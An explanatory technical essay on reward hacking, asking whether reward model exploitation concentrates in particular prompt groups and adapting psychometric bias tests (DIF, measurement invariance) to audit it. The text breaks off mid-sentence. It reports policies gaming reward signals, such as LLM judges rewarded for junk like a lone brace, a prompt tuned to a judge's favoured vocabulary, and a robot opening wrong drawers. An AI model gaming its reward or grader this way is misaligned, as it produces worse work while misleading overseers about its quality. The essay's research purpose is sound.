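# Is reward model exploitation concentrated in particular groups of prompts?

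## Reward models, exploitation and what an average can hide

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a candidate answer and estimates, as a number, how much people would like the answer. Developers need one because training a language model requires far more judgments than people can supply. The reward model learns from people's judgments of a sample of answers and generalizes to new ones. The language model being trained, called the policy, then learns to produce answers that score well. At first, its answers improve as the score rises. With further training, the score may keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this failure reward hacking, overoptimization or exploitation.

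The best-known measurements of reward model exploitation are averages over a mixed set of prompts, so they do not show which prompts are affected. The same average could come from slight harm on every prompt or from severe harm on one topic, one language or the questions of one kind of user.

### How people's choices become a score

Annotators read a prompt $x$ with two answers, $y$ and $y'$, and mark the one they prefer. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It ties the probability of a preference to the difference between two scores:

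$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y'))}}$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, and training adjusts the network so that these probabilities fit the annotators' choices. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance.

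The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change any probability or the ranking of those answers. Such a constant is a prompt offset. Because offsets can differ between prompts, a raw score of 4 on a cooking question and 1 on a tax question is not evidence that the cooking answer is better.

### Two ways of pushing on the score

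Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The last term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference policy, usually the model before this training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is useful because the reward model learned from a different distribution of answers than the one the policy now produces. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that accurate predictions on the first distribution do not guarantee accurate predictions on the second.

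Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's weights. The system draws $n$ answers to a prompt, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the starting policy is given by $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 for a thousand samples and 10 for sixty thousand. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the risk to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. The more answers the system draws, the more likely it is that the top one ranks first because of a scoring error.

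Best-of-n and reinforcement learning differ in where reward model errors cause harm. Best-of-n handles each prompt separately, so a scoring error on tax questions affects only answers to tax questions. Reinforcement learning updates the weights used for every prompt, so a trick that raised scores on tax questions can also appear in answers about cooking.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

By 2022 people had often seen overoptimization but had hardly measured it, because tracking true quality through a training run would take a huge number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters,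 on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimized policies against the proxies, using reinforcement learning and best-of-n, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it at first, peaked and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two short formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

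The coefficient $\alpha$ represents the early benefit and $\beta$ the damage that eventually overtakes it (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient). Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, still held when the experiment was extended to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

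If the proxy score were true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, selection would favour luck as well as quality, so the gold score would lag behind the proxy score but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the observed fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, for which patterns learned from that data no longer hold. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond the lengths it covers. Preference data rarely covers all topics and languages equally well, which is a reason to suspect that exploitation is uneven across prompts, but the experiment did not examine this.

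The curves in Gao and colleagues' paper are averages over many prompts. An appendix follows one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", through a best-of-n run. The proxy score of the chosen answer never falls, going from −0.19 at $n = 1$ to 0.95 at $n = 30{,}000$, but the gold score fluctuates. At $n = 10$ the chosen answer is "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. By $n = 100$ it is a tornado, at −0.34, and at the end of the run it is a pothole, at 0.55. Gao and colleagues remark that single questions do not follow as clean a trend as the average. One riddle with one chosen answer at each step is mostly noise, so this example can't support a general conclusion. But the smooth average curve need not describe any particular prompt. It would look much the same if every prompt's gold score peaked at the same point, or if most prompts kept improving while a few collapsed.

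### What later work confirmed and changed

The pattern also appears in other training setups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall when a language model graded answers against a written list of criteria. On medical questions, a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%.

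For best-of-n and related methods, Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under stated conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimization increases. It can therefore improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. Optimizing an imperfect proxy need not produce the well-known rise and fall, and different groups of prompts need not follow the same pattern.

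In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They showed that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget. Moving the policy further than the preference data can support adds no gain and risks overoptimization. Their results are also averages, taken over 128 test prompts, so a group that made up 5% of the prompts would contain about six.

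Existing remedies are partial. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes scoring with several reward models. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that members of an ensemble make correlated errors when they share their pretraining, so the ensemble would still miss those errors. It also cites evidence that repeated rounds of feedback and training reduce overoptimization, with diminishing gains. Gao and colleagues had derived a similar theoretical result under simplifying assumptions, in which $k$ rounds add an amount proportional to $\log k$.

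### Exploitation on a single prompt

To ask where exploitation happens, one needs a definition that applies to one prompt at a time. Take the policy before and after optimization, sample several answers to prompt $x$ from each, and average the scores. Let $\Delta\hat r(x)$ be the change in proxy reward and $\Delta r(x)$ the change in true reward, the quality that the proxy should track. Exploitation on $x$ is then

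$$E(x) = \frac{\Delta \hat r(x)}{\hat\sigma} - \frac{\Delta r(x)}{\sigma}$$

where $\hat\sigma$ and $\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the two scores over the starting policy's answers. Both steps in this definition earn their keep. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, warns that a raw gap between proxy and true reward depends on the units and the zero point of the proxy. Dividing by a standard deviation deals with the units. Subtracting the starting value removes any prompt offset, and it also removes whatever overrating existed before optimization began.

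The measure can be positive even when the true reward rises. If the proxy rises by 1.0 standard deviation and the true reward by 0.6, then $E(x)$ is 0.4, although the user got a better answer. A stricter test counts an event only when the proxy rises and the true reward falls. Wahi states this test for a policy as a whole. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) applied it to each prompt and found events that checkpoint averages missed in 3 of 12 settings.

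The strict test also misses some exploitation. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised one of a judge's pass rates from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge scored highly, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. This is plainly exploitation, but the strict test does not count it because nothing fell. A careful study would report both measures and explain how it estimated the true reward, which nobody observes directly outside a gold-model experiment.

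### The arithmetic of the average

Divide the prompts into groups, and let $w_g$ be the share of prompts in group $g$. The overall change in true reward is a weighted sum of the changes in the groups:

$$\Delta r = \sum_g w_g\, \Delta r_g$$

Suppose that 95% of prompts gain 0.3 points of true quality and the other 5% lose 2.0. The average change is $0.95 \times 0.3 - 0.05 \times 2.0 = 0.185$, so a team that looked only at the average would see an improvement and ship the model. For the average change to be zero, the 5% would have to lose 5.7 points each, nineteen times the gain on each of the other prompts. If the loss stayed at 2.0, the group would have to make up 13% of the prompts.

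In a similar case from robotics, *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that scores camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer more often, by 10.9 points. When the arm was trained on the simulator's own record of task completion instead, success rose and wrong-drawer openings hardly changed, so the reward model was at fault.

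The problem had not been visible in the reward model's overall accuracy. The model scored the success higher in 85% of pairs of one success and one failure, but in only 54% of pairs where the failure was a wrong-drawer opening, which is close to chance. Wrong-drawer openings made up only about a sixth of the failures before training, and the other failures were easy to recognize, which kept the average high. The groups here are kinds of outcome on one task, not kinds of prompt, so the case is not evidence that exploitation is concentrated in particular prompts. It does show that an average can hide a large effect in practice, both in the reward model's accuracy and in the policy's success rate.

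### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The reward model is biased against this group, so the policy will exploit it there" sounds like one thought. It runs together three claims:

1. The reward model makes more errors on the group's prompts.
2. Optimization finds those errors and makes the answers that benefit from them more common.
3. The resulting loss of quality falls mainly on the group.

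An audit of fixed answers can show that the reward model errs more on one group of prompts, but not that a policy will find those errors. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it, and reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different policies.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) provide much sharper evidence in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They trained a policy on mathematics problems with an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer is correct, as the only source of reward. These judges sometimes accept junk, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The policy almost never produced any of the 14 junk patterns they studied on its own, so they planted the patterns in it at different rates. Before training, they measured how often each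 judge accepted each pattern and how often the policy produced it. Exploitation appeared in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest product of acceptance rate and production rate, whereas the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in 6.

A scoring error does no harm if the policy never finds it. A comparison of two judges shows the same thing. One was more accurate than the other on ordinary answers (0.979 against 0.933), but on hard problems policies exploited the more accurate judge in three runs out of three and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, and the other accepted it on 13%.

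The harm from a judge's errors may not fall on the prompts where it makes the most errors. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only in runs on hard problems, which the starting policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. Their training method compares each answer with others to the same prompt. On an easy problem, most of the group is correct, so a bad answer that the judge accepts earns little extra credit. On a hard problem, it may be the only answer in the group to earn any. Difficulty can therefore concentrate harm in some prompts even if the judge is equally likely to accept a bad answer on all of them.

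Harm can also spread beyond the prompts where it starts. Yang and colleagues note that when many prompts share a generic criterion such as "well-organized", training reinforces a low-effort way of satisfying it on all of them at once. In the same way, an error that earns reward on a few topics could affect answers on every topic.

### The concentration ratio

A single number can express how unevenly exploitation falls. For a group $g$,

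$$C_g = \frac{\text{the group's share of exploitation events}}{\text{the group's share of prompts (or of responses)}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the group has the share of events its size would predict. If 5% of prompts account for 30% of the events, the ratio is 6. The highest possible ratio is one divided by the group's share of prompts, here 20, which occurs when every event comes from the group. When some prompts receive more samples than others, it is better to measure the group's size by its share of responses.

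The ratio counts events but ignores their size, so a group with a few disastrous answers can look the same as one with a few slightly worse answers. The ratio is also unstable in small groups. If six of 128 prompts are in the group and there are twelve events overall, one event in the group gives a ratio of 1.8 and two give 3.6. Any bias in the estimate of true reward also biases the ratio. Comparing ratios across languages or dialects assumes what testing specialists call measurement invariance, which means that answers of equal true quality get the same distribution of scores in every group.

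## How educational testing detects a biased score, and what carries over

When one group of students does worse on a test question, its members may know less about the subject, or something irrelevant in the question may be making it harder for them. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) explains how the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organization behind the GRE and TOEFL exams, distinguishes the two. Analysts compare only people with about the same knowledge and skill, usually judged by their total test scores. If these matched people still perform substantially differently on a question depending on their group, the question shows differential item functioning (DIF).

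Reward models raise the same problem. If a reward model gives Swahili answers lower scores on average than English ones, the policy may be writing worse answers in Swahili, or the reward model may be underrating good ones. Equal averages wouldn't rule out bias either, since the reward model could be overrating poor Swahili answers. To detect bias, an auditor has to compare the scores of Swahili and English answers of equal true quality.

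### Measurement invariance and its levels

Write $S$ for the score, $T$ for the answer's true quality and $G$ for the prompt group. Measurement invariance, as Meredith (1993) defines it in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, is the condition

$$F(S \mid T, G) = F(S \mid T)$$

where $F$ is a probability distribution. For an auditor who already knows an answer's true quality, the group then adds no information about its score. The condition allows the groups to differ in quality, so a reward model may give Swahili answers lower scores if they really are worse. It also covers the whole distribution: a score that is right on average but noisier in Swahili fails it. Meredith adds that invariance between men and women doesn't guarantee invariance once each sex is divided by age. By the same logic, a reward model could pass a comparison of English with Swahili and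 still fail on medical questions in Swahili.

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) restate the definition for machine learning and say that meeting it is necessary for valid comparisons between populations.

Nobody observes $T$ directly, so psychologists usually infer it from several imperfect indicators, such as the subtests of an exam. The standard model for indicator $i$ is

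$$X_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i T + \varepsilon_i$$

The intercept $\tau_i$ is the expected score at $T = 0$, the loading $\lambda_i$ is the number of points that one unit of true quality adds, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Researchers have begun to fit models like this to LLM judges. Comparing the parameters across groups gives four levels of invariance, which *Consequences of Disregarding Metric Invariance on Diagnosis and Prognosis Using Psychological Tests* (Blanco-Canitrot, Alvarado and Ondé, 2018) traces to Meredith. Each level includes the requirements of the levels above it in the table.

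| Level | What must be equal across groups | Example of a failure in a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which qualities each indicator reflects | A "helpfulness" score reflects accuracy in English but politeness in Swahili |
| Metric, or weak | Loadings | The same improvement earns fewer points in Swahili |
| Scalar, or strong | Intercepts | Every Swahili answer scores half a point too low |
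| Strict | Noise variances | Swahili scores are right on average but more erratic |

Researchers normally test the levels in that order. *Development and preliminary validation of the Brief Self-Compassion Inventory* followed it for a questionnaire given to people with cancer, comparing patients by cancer stage, cancer type and gender. At each step, the paper used a chi-squared test to check whether the extra restriction made the model fit significantly worse.

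Real data often fail at the upper levels. Meredith analysed 12 cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men, and got a fully satisfactory fit only by letting some intercepts and noise variances differ between the sexes. He then proved that this model could not hold for the combined population of men and women, although it fitted each group separately.

### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

With an estimate of true quality in hand, a single regression can show what kind of difference there is:

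$$S = a + bT + cG + d\,(T \times G)$$

Let $G$ be 0 for English and 1 for Swahili. If $c = -0.5$ and $d = 0$, the DIF is uniform, and a Swahili answer scores half a point less than an equally good English answer at every level of quality. If instead $b = 1$, $c = 0$ and $d = -0.4$, the DIF is non-uniform, and one unit of extra quality adds 1 point in English but only 0.6 in Swahili. Answers with $T = 0$ then get the same score in both languages, but at $T = 2$ the Swahili answer scores 0.8 points lower.

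In terms of the levels, $c$ corresponds to a difference in intercepts and $d$ to a difference in loadings. The equation has no coefficient for unequal noise, so an auditor has to check for that separately by comparing how widely the scores scatter around the fitted line in each group.

Many outcomes are either right or wrong, such as whether a reward model ranks a pair of answers as people do. In 1990 Hariharan Swaminathan and Jane Rogers proposed using logistic regression for such outcomes, with the log odds of success in place of $S$. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel devised an older method in 1959 to analyse studies of disease, and *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) applied it to test questions. The analyst sorts cases into matched layers, makes a two-by-two table for each layer and combines the tables into one odds ratio. The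 method works best when the odds ratio is similar in every layer. If a question favours one group among weak students and the other among strong students, the two effects can cancel. The logistic version is useful in such cases because it has a separate coefficient for non-uniform DIF.

### A worked example with two languages

Suppose people have compared pairs of answers in English and Swahili, and an auditor wants to know whether a reward model picks the better answer equally often in both languages. The auditor matches pairs by the human preference margin, which is large for clear pairs, where nearly all annotators agree, and small for close pairs, where they split. Each combination of language and margin has 100 pairs.

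| Pairs | English right | English wrong | Swahili right | Swahili wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90 | 10 | 80 | 20 | 2.25 |
| Close | 60 | 40 | 45 | 55 | 1.83 |

For layer $k$, let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the English counts of right and wrong, $C_k$ and $D_k$ the Swahili counts, and $N_k$ the total. The Mantel–Haenszel common odds ratio is

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k} = \frac{9 + 16.5}{4 + 9} \approx 1.96$$

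At a given margin, then, the odds that the reward model ranks a pair correctly are about twice as high in English as in Swahili. ETS converts the odds ratio to its "delta" scale of question difficulty, on which negative values mean that a question is harder for the focal group, here Swahili:

$$\Delta = -2.35 \ln(1.96) \approx -1.58$$

ETS then sorts questions into three categories by the size of the difference and its statistical significance. Under the rules Zieky gives, a question is in category A if its delta is below 1.0 in absolute value or does not differ significantly from zero. It is in category C if the absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.0. All other questions are in category B. *Differential Item Performance by Mantel-Haenszel*, a short guide to the procedure, gives the significance level as 5%.

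By size alone, −1.58 would be a C. But its standard error is about 0.55, so it is almost three standard errors from zero and only about one from −1.0. That makes it a B, a small to moderate difference. With 400 pairs in each cell and the same percentages, the standard error would halve and the result would become a C. A small audit can therefore miss a large difference. ETS has the same problem with its own tests. Zwick (2012) found in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* that the C rule often has low detection rates even in large samples.

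Logistic regression on the same counts gives a Swahili coefficient of −0.61 for close pairs and an interaction of −0.20 with a standard error of 0.51. The gap is slightly wider for clear pairs on the log-odds scale, but this could be due to chance.

Matching matters because the two languages may have different proportions of clear and close pairs. Imagine a reward model that gets 90% of clear pairs and 60% of close pairs right in both languages. If 80% of the English pairs are clear but only 20% of the Swahili pairs are, its overall accuracy is 84% in English and 66% in Swahili. An unmatched comparison would show an 18-point gap even though there is no DIF.

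### What takes the place of the test and the test takers

When this method is applied to a reward model, the reward model is the rater, it rates answers or pairs of answers, and groups of prompts replace groups of test takers. The reward model is like an examiner marking essays in several dialects. Sühr and colleagues point out that research on fairness in machine learning usually treats models as the measuring instruments and people as the subjects, while benchmarks treat language models as the subjects. With a reward model, models both write the answers and score them.

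Matching is the first step that is hard to carry over to reward models. An ETS test has many questions, so analysts can match people on their total score after removing questions that showed elevated DIF in a preliminary analysis. A reward model often produces only one number per answer. Matching on that number would be circular, so the estimate of quality has to come from elsewhere, such as human preferences. That estimate must mean the same thing in every group, which cannot be checked from the reward model's scores. Psychologists face a similar problem. Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019) note in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study* that studies of measurement invariance assume at least one indicator works the same way in all groups.

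In the worked example, careless labelling could produce much of the gap. If a reward model gets 90% of clear Swahili pairs right but one label in eight is wrong, its measured accuracy is 80%, the figure in the table. Random label errors explain the result on close pairs less fully, because they pull measured accuracy toward 50% but never below it. But the observed 45 out of 100 is within sampling error of 50, so the close pairs also provide only limited evidence against the reward model.

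A true difference in quality can also look like bias when the matching captures the wrong quality. Zieky describes a mathematics test with many algebra questions and few on geometry. Matching people on total score mostly matches them on algebra, so a fair geometry question may show DIF. A reward model audit would have the same problem if annotators judged English answers mainly on accuracy and Swahili answers mainly on fluency. For this reason, ETS does not treat the statistic as proof of bias. Its procedures call for people to judge whether the cause is relevant to what the question should measure. Questions that reach category C after a test get several reviews by people who had not worked on it, including outside reviewers. An audit of Swahili answers would need fluent speakers to make that judgment.

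The biggest difference is that optimization changes the answers. Meredith proved that measurement invariance still holds however people are selected by group membership. He also showed that selecting people by test score rules out strong or strict invariance in his factor model, because people with high scores tend to have been lucky. Best-of-$n$ sampling selects answers by score, so a reward model can pass an invariance test on ordinary answers and still fail on the answers that optimization picks out.

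### Why a constant shift drops out

Uniform DIF is serious in an admissions test because applicants compete for the same places. If every member of one group loses half a point, some of them lose a place. Answers to different prompts don't usually compete with each other, so the kinds of bias that matter are different.

Let $h(x)$ be the prompt offset for prompt $x$. Bradley–Terry training uses only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so the preference data don't determine $h(x)$, and its value depends on incidental factors such as the network's starting weights. Two reward models could fit the comparisons equally well even if one scored every answer to a Swahili prompt five points lower than the other did.

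Best-of-$n$ would choose the same answers with either reward model, since a constant can't alter which candidate scores highest. The same holds for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, provided training reaches its optimum. The optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

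Adding $h(x)$ to the reward multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by $e^{h(x)/\beta}$, so the factor cancels. A constant shift for a whole prompt group is an $h(x)$ with the same value for every prompt in the group. This shift breaks scalar invariance, but the policy cannot exploit it.

*Different Kinds of DIF* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) distinguishes absolute measurement, on a scale shared by all groups, from relative measurement, which gives a person's position within a group. A question measures relative position if people answer it by comparing themselves with their own group, as when a child answers "Are you tall?" by thinking of classmates. Bradley–Terry scores are relative, with the prompt as the group. Some audits of dialect bias compare raw scores across prompts, so prompt offsets can affect their results.

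The pair accuracies in the worked example avoid this problem because the two answers in each pair share a prompt, so any offset cancels. Uniform DIF in scores is a constant shift that doesn't affect optimization, but uniform DIF in pair accuracy means that the reward model ranks answers less reliably at every margin, which can harm optimization.

### When the offset matters after all

The cancellation assumes that the training method compares answers only within a prompt. Many reinforcement learning methods multiply each answer's update by its score minus a baseline, which can simply be the average over a mixed batch of prompts. If Swahili scores carry an offset of +3 and good and bad answers differ by only a point or two, nearly every Swahili answer scores above that baseline, so the update makes even the bad ones more likely. Averaged over unlimited fresh samples, the offset's effects cancel,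 because a policy can't make all its answers more probable at once. With few samples they add noise, and common shortcuts such as reusing a batch for several updates can prevent exact cancellation. Methods that subtract each prompt's average score, like the one Lyu and colleagues used in their experiments with junk answers, remove the offset completely.

An offset also affects training when scores are compared with a fixed cutoff. If a negative offset lowers the scores of Swahili answers, a team that keeps only answers scoring above 2 for further training could throw away most of the good ones. An offset also matters when a function squeezes scores into a fixed range. Under the logistic function, a one-point advantage becomes 0.23 when the scores are 0 and 1, but only 0.01 when an offset moves them to 4 and 5. The policy would then gain little reward for improving its answers in that group.

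In a long conversation, the policy can also influence which prompts it gets. If the reward model scores every answer about cooking highly, a policy trained on whole conversations can earn more reward by steering users toward cooking.

Finally, the shift has to apply to every answer to the prompt. Suppose a user writes in Swahili and the policy may reply in Swahili or English. A penalty on Swahili text then lowers the scores of only the Swahili replies, so the policy can avoid it by replying in English.

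### What optimization can exploit

A simple model shows which other failures of invariance matter. Suppose that, among the answers to one prompt, scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. If best-of-$n$ raises the expected score by $k$ standard deviations, it raises expected true quality by $\rho k$. The exploitation measure $E(x)$, the standardized gain in score minus the standardized gain in quality, is then

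$$E = (1 - \rho)\,k$$

For the best of 16 answers, $k$ is about 1.77. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the reward model adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation is 0.89 and $E$ is 0.19.

Now suppose the reward model gives only half a point for each unit of quality in Swahili, with the same noise. The correlation drops to 0.71 and $E$ rises to 0.52. Doubling the noise at the original slope has the same effect. If the slope and the noise both halve, the scores are half as spread out, but best-of-$n$ chooses the same answers. So a lower slope is harmful under best-of-$n$ only if the noise doesn't shrink in proportion.

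Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to the spread of scores. In the formula for the optimal policy, doubling all score differences in a group has the same effect as halving $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty, for that group. Training therefore pushes the policy further from the reference policy on groups with a wider spread, and closer to the point where quality starts to fall. An auditor who standardized the scores within each group before comparing them would erase this difference in spread.

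Unequal noise deserves more attention than it usually gets. Meredith warned that if scores are noisier in one group of applicants, equally qualified people have different chances of selection. Culpepper and colleagues could not test for unequal noise with their method, and concentrated on intercepts. That makes sense for admissions, but the priorities are nearly reversed for reward models, because an intercept usually cancels when responses to the same prompt are compared, while noise does not.

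A group-specific preference for some feature of the answers is more dangerous than noise, because a policy can learn to produce the feature but can't learn to produce random scoring errors. Suppose the reward model gives extra points for a confident tone in Swahili but not in English, and tone is unrelated to quality. If one standard deviation of confidence earns as much as one standard deviation of true quality, the correlation in Swahili falls to 0.67 and $E$ rises to 0.59. The highest-scoring of 16 Swahili answers is also 1.18 standard deviations more confident than the average one. Further training can push the tone well past anything in the preference data.

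In this normal model true quality never falls. In practice it could fall if the tone grew so confident that it hurt the answers.

An auditor can test for such a feature $F$, like length or confidence, by adding it and its interaction with the group to the DIF equation. A nonzero interaction means that the feature is worth more points in one group. This check is necessary because a feature can produce apparent DIF even when the reward model scores it the same way in every group. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores in both languages and Swahili answers are shorter, the Swahili answers will score lower at equal quality. Meredith suspected that most test bias comes from irrelevant traits of this kind.

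### Predicting quality from the score

The comparison so far has started from true quality and looked at the score, but another tradition starts from the score and uses it to predict an outcome. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased for or against a subgroup if it consistently predicted too high or too low an outcome for that subgroup, where the outcome is the one the test was designed to predict. Cleary studied the Scholastic Aptitude Test scores of Black and White students at three integrated colleges. The analyst regresses college grades on test scores in each group and checks whether the lines have the same slope and intercept. The equivalent for a reward model is to regress true quality on the score within each group of prompts.

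It is natural to expect a score that passes one test to pass the other. Roger Millsap, a psychometrician, showed that the two forms of invariance generally conflict when the groups differ in average ability. The reason is regression toward the mean. Suppose English answers have an average true quality of 0 and Swahili answers an average of −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model adds noise with variance 0.25 in both languages, so its scores satisfy strict invariance. The best prediction of an answer's quality is

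$$E[T \mid S, g] = 0.8\,S + 0.2\,\mu_g$$

where $\mu_g$ is the group average. At any given score, a Swahili answer is on average 0.2 worse than an English one, because a high score from a weaker group is more likely to owe something to luck. Cleary's rule would declare this invariant reward model biased in favour of Swahili. To make the two prediction lines coincide, the reward model would have to underrate every Swahili answer by 0.25.

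In this example, a constant bias of any size except 0 and −0.25 breaks both kinds of invariance. Culpepper and colleagues' summary of Millsap's result as a duality, in which one kind of invariance holds whenever the other fails, is therefore too strong as a general statement.

The two standards can lead to opposite conclusions in practice. Earlier studies had found that test scores overpredict the college performance of ethnic minorities, which by Cleary's rule means the tests are biased in their favor. Culpepper and colleagues examined students who entered 176 American colleges between 2006 and 2008. For the SAT mathematics section, they rejected measurement invariance between Black and White students in 74.5% of cohorts. Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower than White students with the same underlying ability, so by the invariance standard the test was biased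 against them. Almost a quarter of the significant gaps in prediction intercepts were no longer significant once the analysis allowed for measurement error, the same source of error as in the Swahili example.

Using the same cutoff for every group creates a related conflict. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, showed that an invariant measure generally won't identify good candidates equally well in groups with different averages. Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, corrected and generalized the result. With the numbers above, suppose an answer is good if its true quality exceeds 0 and a filter keeps answers with scores above 0. The filter keeps 85% of the good English answers and 78% of the good Swahili ones. Among the answers it keeps, 85% of the English ones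 are good, compared with 67% of the Swahili ones. A team that filters training data this way will get worse data in Swahili than in English, even though the reward model is unbiased.

Prediction suits exploitation better. Optimization raises the score, and the slope of quality on score within a prompt measures how much true quality rises with it. Cleary's comparison of intercepts is unnecessary here. Subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the quality estimates removes the prompt offsets and the difference in group averages that caused the conflict in Millsap's result. The auditor should refit the slopes on optimized answers, since a slope fitted on the starting policy's answers may not hold after optimization.

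Whatever estimates true quality, whether a panel of annotators or an LLM judge, should still satisfy measurement invariance. If the judge underrates further improvements in Swahili responses, the policy will appear to be exploiting the reward model on Swahili prompts even when it isn't.

Exploitation can be concentrated in one group of prompts even when the reward model is invariant. Suppose the noise variance is still 0.25, but the true quality of answers to one group of prompts has a variance of 0.25 instead of 1. An extra point of score then predicts 0.5 points of quality in that group and 0.8 elsewhere, and the highest-scoring of 16 answers has an $E$ of 0.52 in that group and 0.19 elsewhere. The reward model scores equally good answers the same way in every group, but when the candidates are close in quality, noise has more influence on which one it selects.

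## Designing a test for concentrated exploitation

To find out which groups of prompts are exploited most, a researcher has to optimize a policy against the reward model on several groups and compare how the true reward changes in each, because an audit of fixed answers can't settle the question.

### Groups, pressure and their interaction

Before seeing any scores, the researcher writes down the groups and a rule that assigns each prompt to one of them. Prompts are easy to group by language, but grouping them by topic requires a definition that different labellers would apply in the same way. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of DIF methods, distinguishes groups that analysts can observe from latent groups, which they must infer from the responses they are testing. Latent groups are harder to work with because the analyst must estimate group membership and how the score behaves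 for each group at the same time.

The next step is to raise the pressure. For best-of-$n$, the researcher draws one large pool of $N$ answers to each prompt and sorts it by proxy reward, lowest first. If $r_{(i)}$ is the true reward of the $i$-th answer in that order, the average result of best-of-$n$ over every possible subset of the pool is

$$\hat R(n) = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\; r_{(i)}$$

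The fraction is the probability that answer $i$ has the highest proxy reward in a random subset of $n$. Aouad and colleagues used this kind of estimator, with 8,192 answers per prompt, because it is much less noisy than a single draw. People can't rate thousands of answers per prompt, so a study with human raters would have them judge only the answers selected at a few values of $n$.

Best-of-$n$ applies the same amount of optimization to every group, because its KL divergence depends only on $n$ as long as the pool contains few duplicates. This isn't guaranteed in reinforcement learning, where by a given checkpoint the policy may have moved twice as far on Swahili prompts as on English ones. Comparing groups at the same checkpoint shows which ones the trained policy performs worse on, but finding where the reward model fails under less optimization requires comparing them at the same KL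 divergence.

The last step is to test whether the effect of pressure depends on the group. With $s$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward on prompt $i$ in group $g$ is roughly

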